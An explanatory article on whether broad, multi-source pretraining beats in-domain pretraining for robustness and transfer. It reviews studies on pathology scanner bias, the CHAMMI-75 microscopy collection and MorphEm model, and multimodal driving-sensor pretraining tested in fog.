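# Pretraining on many sensors and sources versus one domain: effects on robustness and transfer

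## Broad and narrow pretraining, and what a fair comparison needs

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage in building a machine-learning model. Engineers train the model on a large, mostly unlabelled dataset before they adapt it to a particular task. For example, a hospital that wants software to spot tumours on microscope slides might have only a few thousand slides with a pathologist's diagnosis, but it might also have several million unlabelled images that it can use for pretraining.

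In-domain pretraining uses the kind of data the model will be used on, such as slides from the hospital's own scanner. Broad pretraining uses more varied data, which might be slides from forty laboratories or might also include X-rays and holiday photographs. People who favour broad pretraining hope it will improve robustness, meaning that performance falls little when the test data differ from the training data, and transfer, meaning that the model is useful for tasks and data it was not trained on. The argument for in-domain pretraining is that every training step uses data similar to what the model will be used on. Both arguments have some merit, and simple arithmetic shows when each choice is better.

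### What pretraining produces

After pretraining, people keep the encoder, the part of the model that turns an input (an image, a stretch of heart signal, a paragraph) into a representation. A representation is a list of numbers, often a couple of thousand long, that later tasks use in place of the raw data. A good encoder gives two images of the same tissue type similar lists even if their pixels look quite different.

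A linear probe is a test of an encoder that takes little compute. The tester freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the encoder's output for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Because the classifier is so simple, its accuracy mostly reflects how easy the encoder has already made it to tell the classes apart. Fine-tuning trains some or all of the pretrained model on labelled data for one task. It often scores higher, but it can also repair a mediocre representation, and the two tests can rank the same pair of encoders differently.

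Without labels, the training signal has to come from the data. Masked reconstruction hides parts of the input and trains the model to predict them from the rest. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the best-known version for images, the masked autoencoder, in which the encoder processes only the visible patches and a lightweight decoder fills in the missing ones. To fill in half a cell nucleus, a model must learn something about nuclei. It also learns something about the camera's colour cast and noise, since those are in the missing pixels too.

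Contrastive learning trains an encoder to pull the representations of a matching pair together and push those of other pairs apart. A matching pair is typically two crops of one image with the colours altered. The choice of pairs determines what the encoder learns to ignore. If the two crops always differ in brightness, for example, brightness doesn't help to match them. Pairs can also combine modalities, as in CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, which learned from images matched with their captions.

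Self-distillation trains a student network to match a teacher network's output on another view of the same input, without pushing apart the representations of different inputs. The teacher's weights are typically a running average of the student's, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that describes the method DINO. Some asymmetry between the two networks is necessary, because otherwise their outputs could match perfectly by being the same for every image.

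### Four kinds of breadth

"Diverse data" can mean several things, and they don't have the same effects.

Pretraining data that is broad in modality combines different kinds of signal, such as colour images with radar, or heart signals with text. Data that is broad in device comes from different instruments within the same modality, such as slides digitised by five makes of scanner. This kind of breadth is the most directly relevant to device shift, where the instrument changes between training and use but the modality stays the same. Data that is broad in source was collected by different people in different places, such as hospitals, websites, or laboratories that stain tissue differently. Data that is broad in subject matter shows different things, such as lungs and kidneys, or birds and kitchens.

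A dataset can have a lot of one kind of breadth and almost none of another. A billion web photographs cover a huge range of subjects and thousands of cameras, but they are all one modality and may include very few images from slide scanners. Data from a research car that drives around one town with a camera, a radar and a thermal sensor covers several modalities but has little other breadth.

Real collections also mix these kinds of variation. A slide from another hospital usually comes with another scanner and another staining recipe, so any of these could explain why a model does worse on it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which introduces a correction method called SPECTRA, cites a benchmark of 20 pathology models across 34 medical centres that found persistent sensitivity to non-biological variation. This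 result concerns differences between sources, which include differences between devices. Isolating the effect of the device requires scanning the same tissue on more than one scanner. The dataset *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on 5 scanners, which gives 2,400 aligned patches. If a model's output changes between two patches of the same sample, the tissue can't be the reason.

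Tests on repeated scans suggest that a large pretraining set does not by itself make a model robust to scanner differences. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) benchmarked large pretrained pathology models on a multi-scanner dataset and found that scanner bias remained. Another experiment on identical slides, also cited in the SPECTRA paper, found that neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. The models' overall ability to separate positive from negative cases stayed largely stable across scanners, but their probability estimates shifted, so a patient near a decision threshold could be classified differently depending on the scanner.

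### Why breadth can help

For example, suppose a microscope records every cell in two colour channels. A healthy cell reads (40, 20) and a diseased one reads (60, 20). Anyone with data from this microscope alone would find that a first-channel reading above 50 means disease. They could also divide the first reading by the second and call anything above 2.5 diseased. Both rules classify every cell from this microscope correctly, so its data give no reason to prefer the second.

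A second device multiplies both channels by 1.5, so the healthy cell reads (60, 30) and the brightness rule classifies it as diseased. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a healthy cell on the second device and a diseased cell on the first both read 60 in the first channel. The ratio is still 2 for healthy cells and 3 for diseased ones, but only someone with data from both devices could have known to prefer it.

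| Device | Healthy cell | Diseased cell | Healthy ratio | Diseased ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (40, 20) | (60, 20) | 2 | 3 |
| Second (multiplies by 1.5) | (60, 30) | (90, 30) | 2 | 3 |
| Third (adds 20) | (60, 40) | (80, 40) | 1.5 | 2 |

The third device adds a constant 20 to both channels, and here the ratio fails as well. A diseased cell now has a ratio of 2, exactly what a healthy cell has on the other two machines, so the ratio rule misses every case. There is a way out if the image includes a blank patch of glass, which would read (0, 0) on the first two devices and (20, 20) on the third: subtract the blank, then divide. But a model pretrained on the first two devices had no reason to attend to blank glass. Breadth protects against the kinds of variation that are in the pretraining data, and the protection may stop there. (Without the blank, no rule could cope with every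 mixture of multiplier and offset. A device that doubles the readings and subtracts 20 turns a healthy cell into (60, 20), the first device's reading for disease.)

The pretraining objective matters here as much as the data. Suppose contrastive learning pairs measurements of the same cell from the first and second devices. The encoder must then give (40, 20) and (60, 30) similar representations, and both have the same 2:1 ratio. SPECTRA applies this idea to real pathology models by training them further on image tiles spatially matched across scanners and stains.

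Masked reconstruction on unmatched images from the same devices can instead encourage an encoder to keep a device signature, meaning information about the instrument and not the subject. For example, when the second channel is hidden and the first reads 60, the missing value is 20 if the first device took the image and 30 if the second one did, so knowing the device helps with the prediction. Training on several devices makes it possible to find the feature that is stable across them, but the encoder may still keep features that aren't.

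### Why breadth can hurt

The cost side is easiest to see with a simplified rule for how much useful data a model has had:

D_eff = D_in + t × D_out

D_in is the number of in-domain examples and D_out is the number of outside examples. The weight t is how many in-domain examples one outside example is worth. D_eff, the effective data, is the number of in-domain examples that would produce the same result on their own.

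Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 of its own slides and access to a million outside images. If t is 0.05, each outside image is worth a twentieth of a slide, so the effective data come to 10,000 + 50,000 = 60,000, six times what the laboratory had. If t is 0.001, the total is 11,000, a 10% gain from processing a hundred times more images. If t is −0.005, the outside images reduce the total to 5,000, half of what the laboratory had on its own.

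That sum is for adding outside data to a fixed in-domain set. The calculation changes when outside data replaces in-domain data. Suppose the set can hold 100,000 images and in-domain images are plentiful. Using only in-domain images gives an effective size of 100,000, while replacing half of them with outside images at t = 0.3 gives 50,000 + 15,000 = 65,000. Adding outside images helps whenever t is above zero, but swapping them in helps only when t is above one. So a study that adds outside data and one that swaps it in can both be right while reaching opposite conclusions about the same data.

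Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, ran both comparisons on photographs of species, objects and scenes, testing breadth of subject matter. Pretraining on 250,000 species photographs gave a linear-probe accuracy of 45.1% on species. Adding 250,000 more species photographs raised it to 47.7%. Adding 250,000 object photographs instead lowered it to 44.4%, which is 0.7 points below the original set and 3.3 points below the all-species set of the same size. Among pairings of two datasets, addition helped only for scenes, where extra object photographs raised accuracy from 48.5% to 49.0%, compared with 49.9% for the same number of extra scenes. In the terms of the rule, t was a little below zero for species and, by straight-line interpolation, about a third for scenes. Cole and colleagues suspect that varied images are too easy to tell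 apart, which makes the contrastive task less demanding for the encoder. They used mainly one method, at a small scale by current standards, so the signs of these effects may not carry over to every large model.

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of measuring transfer in units of data. They pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They then asked how much additional Python a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to do as well, and called that amount the "effective data transferred". For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it was about 300 million characters, a thousand times the fine-tuning data. The pretraining text had 24 billion characters, so each one was worth roughly an eightieth of a character of Python. Outside data worth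 this little per character can still be useful when they are abundant and in-domain data are scarce.

The same experiments show why a constant t is a simplification. Hernandez and colleagues found that, while Python was scarce, the transferred amount followed a power law:

D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. With the same pretraining, a model ten times larger has about 2.4 times as much effective data transferred. Ten times more Python raises the amount only about 1.5 times, so it shrinks relative to the Python available. Small models with plenty of Python ended up worse when pretrained than when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", suggesting that pretraining had left the weights hard to adapt to the new data, though they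 did little tuning and thought larger models might behave differently.

Researchers still use the additive rule. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, fitted a weight for every ordered pair of six kinds of medical scan. An abdominal CT scan had a weight of 0.04 relative to a head-and-neck PET scan, so 25 of the CT scans counted as one PET scan. Their best mixture therefore gave PET 56.3% of the training budget directly. Each kind of scan combines a modality with a body part, so the 0.04 reflects both the difference between CT and PET and the difference between abdomen and neck. Their fitting procedure kept every weight at zero or above, so it could not have detected harm. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used a method that allows negative values to measure transfer between pairs of languages, and found that some languages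 interfered with each other.

Outside examples can become less useful as they accumulate. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) models the transferred part as a power of the amount of outside data. If that power were one half, a hundred times more outside data would bring only ten times more benefit. Outside datasets also interact. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 language models with known training mixtures and estimated that code and mathematics together helped more than the sum of their separate contributions, while text from books and encyclopedias slowed progress on coding tests. These are associations across existing models, but training runs on mixtures predicted to be good and bad did rank in the predicted order. A single t can't capture diminishing returns, interactions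 between datasets, or the competition for capacity when one model has to store many unlike things.

### What to hold equal

A broad model may outperform a narrow one for reasons other than breadth. Isolating the effect of breadth requires models with the same architecture, starting weights and training objective, trained with the same amount of data and compute.

It is hard to equalise the amount of data and the compute at the same time. Compute grows with the number of examples the model processes, counting repeats, so a team that adds outside images must either give the broad model more compute or show it each in-domain image fewer times. Hammoud, Das and colleagues (2024), in *On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning*, fixed the compute at 50 million processed images and started from 65,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. Doubling the set with photographs of other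 kinds of object halved the number of passes over the originals, from about 800 to about 400, and lowered accuracy by about one point from 72.3%. Doubling the set with web images of the same 100 kinds helped almost as much as doubling it with more images from the original dataset.

At a larger scale, Hammoud and colleagues compared one pass over 98 million varied photographs with about 77 passes over the 1.28 million in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled object photographs. With one common method and network, the ImageNet model was much better at recognising pet breeds (79.5% against 58.9%) and slightly worse at recognising places (48.8% against 50.1%). Even with equal compute, which dataset works better depends on how close each one is to the task.

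Differences in objective or architecture can be mistaken for effects of the data just as easily. CLIP usually beats DINO as the visual part of models that handle images and text. Its captions could explain this, but so could the amount of training, since the original CLIP processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, against 384 million for DINO. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, retrained both with the same architecture, the same 10 million images and the same number of passes. In a linear probe on ImageNet, the official CLIP had led DINO by 3.4 points, but the retrained CLIP trailed by 0.6. CLIP's lead of about 20 points at telling car models apart remained almost as large after retraining. The lead on cars therefore looks like a real effect of learning from captions, unlike the ImageNet lead, and the official scores alone could not have shown this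 difference.

Starting weights are the easiest item to overlook, since many teams begin from a model that someone else has pretrained. A model trained on one domain isn't narrow if it started from broadly pretrained weights. The effect of this head start also changes during training. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on a single language, those that started from a multilingual model led at first, but those that started from scratch overtook them after between 144 and 283 billion tokens (word fragments), depending on the language. A comparison that stopped at 100 billion tokens would therefore have favoured the multilingual start, while one that stopped at 300 billion would have favoured training from scratch.

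Even with all five items equal, a broad mixture can combine its sources in different proportions. On a classification task with brain MRI scans, Lee and colleagues got 67.4% accuracy from pretraining on a single modality, 66.9% from a mixture in proportion to the available data, and 69.7% from a mixture that took transfer into account. Trying only the proportional mixture would have led to the conclusion that breadth doesn't help. The test can also bias the comparison, since a model with higher accuracy on ordinary data tends to do better on shifted data too. A measure called effective robustness corrects for this.

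Controls on this scale are expensive because both models have to be trained again. Training the original CLIP took about 73,000 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues trained their controlled versions on four GPUs over three days, and they name the small dataset as the main limit of their study. Carefully matched comparisons tend to be small, and the large models people use often differ in several of the five respects at once.

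## Microscopy: 75 studies against a single imaging type

A photograph has three colour channels, but a fluorescence microscope records a separate channel for each dye, and biologists choose the dyes to suit their question. One laboratory's images might have two channels, showing the nucleus and the cell's internal skeleton, while another's have five or fourteen. Most models accept only a fixed set of channels, so researchers have usually trained a new model for each kind of experiment.

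In *CHAMMI-75*, Agrawal, Peters and colleagues (2025) instead combined public images from 75 biological studies and pretrained a model called MorphEm on them. They compared MorphEm with models pretrained on other data and ran ablations, which leave out part of the data to measure its effect.

### Building the collection

The images came from 18 hosting platforms and include 16 organisms, 223 cell lines and 25 types of channel. The team started with about 26.7 million multi-channel images, many of them nearly identical. From three-dimensional stacks they kept only slices near the middle, which left 24.2 million images. Nearly three quarters of those were frames from a single time-lapse study, in which the cells barely move between frames. Keeping only evenly spaced frames from the time-lapse studies cut the total to 6.8 million, and removing some of the untreated control cells cut it to 5.9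 million. The team then discarded images that were almost black and thinned out the larger studies by grouping images with similar brightness patterns and keeping one from each group, which left about 2.8 million.

Without this thinning, one of the 75 sources would have supplied most of the collection. The team also used segmentation software to locate 1.8 billion cells, so that the training crops would contain cells rather than empty background.

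### Two ways to handle a varying number of channels

Agrawal and colleagues compared two methods that both use a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token (a list of numbers). Its attention layers update each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. If the image is 224 pixels wide and the patches are 16 pixels wide, each channel gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens.

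The bag-of-channels method treats every channel as a separate grey image. During pretraining, the encoder receives one channel at a time, with no indication of which dye it shows. To represent a five-channel image after pretraining, the software runs the encoder on each channel and joins the five outputs end to end. MorphEm's encoder produces 384 numbers per channel, so the full representation has 1,920. The encoder can process any channel, including one from a dye that was not in the pretraining data, but it never compares two channels, so any comparison has to happen in the classifier that uses the joined features.

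Multi-channel attention puts the patches from all the channels into one sequence, which has 980 tokens for a five-channel image. It marks each token's channel type by adding a learned list of numbers called a channel embedding. The attention layers can then relate a protein in one channel to the nucleus in another. This takes more compute than processing each channel separately, because attention compares every token with every other. The single sequence needs 980², or about 960,000, comparisons, while five separate runs need 5 × 196², or about 192,000. In practice, multi-channel attention took three to five times as many GPU-hours.

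The extra compute did not pay off. Bag of channels scored up to 19% higher in relative terms, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that relationships between channels are hard to learn without labels. De Lorenci, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning*, who developed the version of bag of channels that MorphEm uses, offer a more specific explanation. They pretrained both methods on three sets of images and took care that both processed the same amount of data:

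- the Human Protein Atlas, which shows where proteins sit inside cells;
- JUMP, a collection of treated cells stained with Cell Painting, a standard recipe with five channels;
- a broad mixture of 7.7 million images from five collections, which included the atlas but not JUMP.

They then froze the encoders and tested them on identifying protein location in the atlas, the treatment in JUMP, and the stage of cell division in a third dataset, from the Allen Institute.

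| Pretraining data | Method | Protein location | Treatment | Division stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Atlas only | Bag of channels | 65.2 | 40.2 | 89.8 |
| Protein Atlas only | Attention | 65.5 | 35.3 | 80.0 |
| JUMP only | Bag of channels | 31.6 | 41.3 | 90.5 |
| JUMP only | Attention | 29.5 | 53.4 | 81.8 |
| Broad mixture | Bag of channels | 61.7 | 45.2 | 90.5 |
| Broad mixture | Attention | 57.4 | 39.4 | 87.2 |

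After pretraining on JUMP, the attention model identified JUMP treatments far better than bag of channels did (53.4 against 41.3), but it did worse on both of the other datasets. De Lorenci and colleagues conclude that comparing channels during pretraining favours features specific to one dataset. This makes sense, since the relationship between two dyes is useful only when both are present.

The table also compares broad and in-domain pretraining using the same method. With bag of channels, the broad mixture was 3.5 points worse than the atlas alone at locating proteins, but 3.9 points better than JUMP alone at identifying JUMP treatments. On division stage, it only equalled the model pretrained on JUMP, even though the mixture contained Allen Institute images and JUMP did not. In-domain pretraining with attention had the best treatment score in the table, by 8 points. A laboratory that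 always uses the same dyes and has plenty of images might reasonably choose this approach.

One would expect bag of channels to struggle with protein location, because locating a protein means comparing its channel with the others. De Lorenci and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the task, with unfamiliar cell types and proteins. When they classified each cell by its nearest neighbour in the representation, bag of channels scored 43.0 against attention's 55.6. With a linear probe, which can weigh features from different channels against each other, the scores were much closer, at 74.9 and 76.7. The separate outputs had therefore kept most of the necessary information.

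Newer designs try to get the benefits of both methods. Zhang (2026), in *ChanSFormer*, points out that channel embeddings exist only for the channels in the pretraining data. Zhang's model drops them and gives each channel its own summary token, while still allowing information to pass between channels. (Some satellite models handle the same problem by feeding each channel's wavelength into the input layer.)

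### Which kinds of breadth mattered

For the ablations, Agrawal and colleagues pretrained bag-of-channels models on different parts of the collection and measured each one's CHAMMI score, an average over six tasks drawn from the Allen Institute's cells, the Human Protein Atlas and a set of Cell Painting images. The tasks involve conditions that differ from the labelled examples, such as new cell types or treatments.

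The largest difference was between the specialists, each pretrained only on the dataset it would be tested on, and the broad model, pretrained on all of CHAMMI-75. The specialists averaged 35.2, about 28% below the broad model's 48.8. But each specialist had about 33,000 images and the broad model had 2.8 million, roughly 85 times as many, so this comparison changes the amount of data as well as its variety.

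Other results in the paper give a rough idea of how much the number of images matters. The team also pretrained on a sample of 560,000 images from the same studies, and the full set scored 9.8% higher on CHAMMI. The sample therefore scored about 44.4, so around a third of the gap between the specialists and the broad model came from adding images without adding studies. On a separate protein-location test, going from 10 studies to 74 (and from 178,000 images to 560,000) added 1.5 points, while using five times as many images from the same 74 studies added more than 4.

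The ablation on microscopy type compared two models trained on almost the same number of images. One used 278,735 images from the two most common types, fluorescence and epifluorescence, and the other used 281,823 images from the remaining twelve. The two-type model scored 36.1 and the twelve-type model 41.5, a relative difference of 13%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the representation improves mainly because of the variety of imaging processes.

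The scores on the separate datasets make this conclusion less certain. The twelve-type model was 27% better on the Human Protein Atlas and 16% better on the Allen Institute's cells, but about 4% worse on Cell Painting. The atlas and the Allen Institute both use confocal microscopes, and the collection's metadata treat confocal as a separate type. The twelve-type set therefore probably included images from the same collections as two of the three tests, while the two-type set did not. If so, some of the 13% improvement comes from pretraining on data similar to the test data, which supports in-domain pretraining. Repeating the experiment with several pairs of microscopy types, and with the test collections removed from both pretraining sets, would separate the effect of variety from the effect of similarity to the test data.

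The other kinds of breadth had much smaller effects. Pretraining on the two most common magnifications was about 3% worse than pretraining on the other thirteen. Pretraining on the two most common cell lines was between 1% and 2% worse than pretraining on the other 221. Models pretrained for the same number of steps on images with two, three, four or five channels all scored within about 1% of each other. This is weak evidence about channel variety in general, because a bag-of-channels encoder processes one channel at a time whatever the image contains. The paper reports one score per training set and no spread across repeated runs, so differences this small could be noise.

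In another ablation, the team ranked the studies by how similar their images were to the Human Protein Atlas, and compared the ten most similar with the ten least similar. The similar studies gave a score about 7% higher on the atlas, but about 5% lower on each of the other two datasets. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 40.3 and 40.5. The additive rule, with different weights for different targets, would predict much the same trade-off.

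### MorphEm against other models

Agrawal and colleagues compared MorphEm with four other models. SubCell is a family of specialist models pretrained on the Human Protein Atlas. OpenPhenom, from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, learned by masked reconstruction of Cell Painting images. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, learned from 142 million ordinary photographs. The team trained the fourth, IDRCell, with the same method as MorphEm but on an older collection of 100,000 microscope images from 79 sources. The rows below use different measures, but higher is always better.

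| Test | MorphEm | SubCell | OpenPhenom | DINOv2 | IDRCell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAMMI score | 48.8 | 53.4 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| Protein location | 58.9 | 69.3 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 44.1 |
| Detecting a compound's effect | 76.3 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Grouping compounds by target | 6.8 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Finding drug–gene interactions | 75.5 | 75.4 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| 14-channel neurons | 80.5 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
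| Blood cells, two clinical sites | 66.7 | 56.3 | 62.7 | 57.4 | 53.5 |

SubCell has the highest score in the first four rows. Its lead in CHAMMI score comes entirely from the Human Protein Atlas part, where it scored 76.8 against MorphEm's 55.8. MorphEm was ahead on the Allen Institute's cells (61.7 against 55.1) and slightly ahead on Cell Painting (28.7 against 28.3). The protein-location test also uses atlas images, so SubCell's two large leads are both on its own training source, as one would expect from in-domain pretraining.

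The comparison is uneven in other ways too. SubCell uses a larger network, and its training, unlike MorphEm's, included biological labels. It comes as four models for different sets of channels, each trained in two ways, and the table gives the best result for each test. A biologist with a new dataset wouldn't know in advance which version to pick. But SubCell accepts at most four channels, so its low score on 14-channel images could reflect its input format as much as its narrow pretraining.

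Overlap between pretraining and test data is another concern. Four of the six benchmarks behind the table share images with CHAMMI-75, although the team kept the plates for the two compound tests out of pretraining. The drug–gene test uses 122,880 images from one study, and the pretraining set includes 65,048 images from the same study. Pretraining used no labels, but having seen the images could still help a model. On the drug–gene test, however, the five models are within one point of each other.

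The last two rows are the cleanest evidence that breadth helps, because neither test shares images with the pretraining set. In the neuron test, a linear probe distinguishes cells with one altered gene from unaltered cells, using five Cell Painting channels and nine protein markers. MorphEm scored highest, while a model pretrained on the neuron images reached only 73.7. But IDRCell was 1.4 points behind MorphEm with a small fraction of the images, and CellProfiler, a program that measures thousands of hand-designed features such as cell size and texture, scored 78.3 with no pretraining.

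The blood-cell test is closer to the clinical case. The images come from blood banks in Switzerland and Canada, and a classifier trained at one site sorts red blood cells from the other into seven shapes. MorphEm scored 66.7%, 4 points ahead of OpenPhenom and 10 ahead of SubCell. The test images are bright-field, meaning they show cells under ordinary light without fluorescent dyes, and CHAMMI-75 includes bright-field images, some of them of blood. The ranking doesn't follow breadth closely, since OpenPhenom came second after pretraining only on Cell Painting, and IDRCell came last despite its 79 sources. The paper doesn't give accuracy for training and testing at the same site, so we can't tell whether MorphEm loses less when the site changes or is just better at recognising blood cells.

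### An outside test, and the traces of each study

*JUMP-lite* (Muñoz, Fredin Haslum and colleagues, 2026) has since tested MorphEm independently on Cell Painting images of more than 24,000 treatments from six laboratories. It divided each model's score on a task by the best score on that task, then averaged the results over eleven tasks. MorphEm reached 0.944, followed by CellProfiler at 0.936, DINOv2 at 0.721, SubCell at 0.715 and OpenPhenom at 0.688.

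This supports MorphEm's lead over other pretrained models, though MorphEm and OpenPhenom both had some JUMP images in their pretraining data. That exposure can't be the whole explanation, since OpenPhenom came last of the five. SubCell ranked low here despite leading the compound tests above. Muñoz and colleagues ran every model with its default settings, but SubCell needs its version chosen manually, which may explain part of the difference. MorphEm's near-tie with CellProfiler fits less well with a benefit from broad pretraining. CellProfiler was better at detecting whether a treatment had any effect, while MorphEm was better at matching compounds to the genes they act on. CellProfiler also had more images per sample, which may have helped it.

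Even after broad pretraining, MorphEm's representations reflected where an image came from. When Agrawal and colleagues plotted the representations of about 1,000 cells from each of the 75 studies, the points grouped mainly by study, as they did for DINOv2 and OpenPhenom. Some of this grouping is legitimate because the studies contain different organisms and dyes, so the plot doesn't isolate the imaging device's effect the way repeated scans of one sample would.

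A narrower test used 302 compounds that three laboratories had photographed with the same type of microscope. After a standard statistical correction for differences between laboratories, MorphEm's features scored 1.7% higher than CellProfiler's and 11.8% higher than IDRCell's on measures of biological signal. Agrawal and colleagues still recommend applying this kind of correction.

The training method probably explains why it remains necessary. MorphEm learned by self-distillation on crops of the same image, which come from the same microscope. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to discard information about the microscope, however many microscopes are in the collection.

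## Vehicle sensors: generic multimodal weights against in-domain training

The images in CHAMMI-75 vary a lot, but they all come from microscopes. The sensors on a test car differ more fundamentally. A colour camera records reflected light, a thermal camera records heat, and a lidar times laser pulses to measure distance. There are billions of colour photographs, but recordings from the other sensors are scarce. Someone building an object detector can start from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs, or gather the available driving data and pretrain on that.

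Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?*, compared the two options. They fine-tuned the same network, a vision transformer, from six sets of starting weights. Four sets are public and came from photographs:

- ViT, which learned to classify labelled photographs;
- MAE, the masked autoencoder;
- DINO, which learned by self-distillation;
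- MultiMAE, which extends the masked autoencoder to several modalities.

The team made the other two by pretraining on driving data, starting one from the ViT weights and the other from the MultiMAE weights. The driving data are in-domain in subject matter but varied in modality, device and source. MultiMAE's photographs cover far more subjects, but they all come from colour cameras.

### What an event camera records

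Most of the sensors produce something like a picture. A near-infrared camera records light just beyond visible red, and a depth map gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Event cameras are less familiar. An ordinary camera stores a full image at fixed intervals, while each pixel of an event camera works independently and sends a signal only when its brightness has changed enough. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026) gives the condition for an event:

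log I(t) − log I(t_last) = ±C

I is the brightness at the pixel, t_last is the time of its previous event and C is a fixed threshold. If C is 0.2, a rise in brightness of about 22% triggers an event. If a headlight raises a pixel from 100 to 150, the logarithm of I rises by 0.41 and the pixel sends two positive events. A parked car in front of a stationary camera, in steady light, produces no events.

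An event camera outputs a list of positions, times and signs, with timing accurate to about a microsecond. According to *Event-based Vision* (2019), these cameras also handle a much wider range of brightness than ordinary ones (140 decibels against 60), which helps at night or at the end of a tunnel. To turn the list into an image, Montello and colleagues counted the events at each pixel over 50 milliseconds. Five time slices, with separate counts for positive and negative events, give ten channels.

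### How MultiMAE works

Bachmann, Mizrahi and colleagues (2022), in *MultiMAE*, pretrained their model on the photographs in ImageNet. Each photograph came with a depth map and a segmentation map, which labels every pixel with the kind of thing it shows. No sensor measured the depth and nobody drew the labels. Two other trained networks estimated both from the photograph. Pretraining then repeats these steps:

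1. The software cuts the photograph and its two maps into 196 patches each, which makes 588 in total. A separate input layer for each modality turns its patches into tokens of the same length.
2. It keeps 98 tokens, a sixth of the total, and hides the rest. It draws each modality's share at random, with every split equally likely, so one draw might keep 90 depth patches and another might keep about 33 of each kind.
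3. One shared encoder processes the 98 visible tokens together, so its attention layers can relate a colour patch to a depth patch.
4. A small decoder for each modality predicts the hidden patches. It starts from that modality's own visible tokens and draws on the encoder's output for all three.
5. The training loss counts errors on the hidden patches only.

When random masking hides nearly all of the colour patches, the decoder has to reconstruct the image mostly from depth and labels, so the encoder has to learn how the modalities relate.

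The pretrained encoder needs a new input layer for each new sensor. Montello and colleagues made this layer by averaging the colour layer's weights over its three channels and copying the average to every channel of the new sensor. They then fine-tuned the whole network.

### Driving data with missing sensors

The driving collection combines 16 public datasets, with 826,655 scenes and 2.82 million images. Every scene has a colour image and a segmentation map, again produced by a trained network. About 56% have a thermal image, 46% a depth map, 21% event data and 19% a near-infrared image. No scene has all six, because none of the datasets includes both event data and near-infrared images.

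These gaps raise the question of how much each sensor should count in training. Let L(i, m) be the reconstruction error for modality m in scene i. A batch has N scenes, N_m of them contain modality m, and scene i has M_i modalities. Montello and colleagues tried three ways to combine the errors, where the sums include only images that exist:

- No balancing: L = (1/N) × Σ_i Σ_m L(i, m)
- Modality balancing: L = Σ_m (1/N_m) × Σ_i L(i, m)
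- Sample balancing: L = (1/N) × Σ_i (1/M_i) × Σ_m L(i, m)

Suppose a batch has four scenes. Each has a colour image with an error of 0.2, and one also has an event image with an error of 0.6.

| Method | Calculation | Loss | Share from the event image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8) / 4 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Modality balancing | 0.2 + 0.6 | 0.80 | 75% |
| Sample balancing | (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 | 0.25 | 30% |

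Modality balancing keeps a rare sensor influential, but it can let a single noisy event image dominate an update. Sample balancing gives each image less weight when its scene has more sensors, although it is from those scenes that the encoder can learn how sensors relate. Sample balancing did worst in shortened training runs, with a detection score of 35.8 on a combination of colour, near-infrared, depth and radar. Modality balancing scored 37.2 and no balancing 37.5, and the difference between those two is within random variation. The team chose modality balancing for the final models so that common sensors wouldn't outweigh rare ones.

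### Fog

The fog tests use a dataset that Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) collected over 10,000 km of winter driving in northern Europe for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They labelled fog as dense when visibility fell below 100 metres. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and gives fewer false alarms. All columns except the first are for dense fog.

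| Starting weights | Colour, clear weather | Colour | Near-infrared | Colour + near-infrared | Colour + depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 61.91 | 54.98 | 57.21 | 61.44 | 49.33 |
| MAE | 65.79 | 59.11 | 60.85 | 66.75 | 54.72 |
| DINO | 65.25 | 60.27 | 61.59 | 63.47 | 53.09 |
| MultiMAE | 70.41 | 66.91 | 69.24 | 71.93 | 61.85 |
| In-domain, from ViT | 69.43 | 61.15 | 65.12 | 69.71 | 58.78 |
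| In-domain, from MultiMAE | 71.39 | 68.08 | 69.33 | 74.47 | 61.07 |

With colour input in dense fog, MultiMAE scores more than 6 points higher than the other public weights, and in-domain training adds another 1.2 points. When Montello and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, the average was 68.3 with in-domain training (standard deviation 1.2) and 67.1 without it (standard deviation 0.7), so this gain could be chance. The general pattern is more reliable, because in-domain training from MultiMAE weights beat MultiMAE in 29 of 32 combinations of input and weather, mostly by less than two points.

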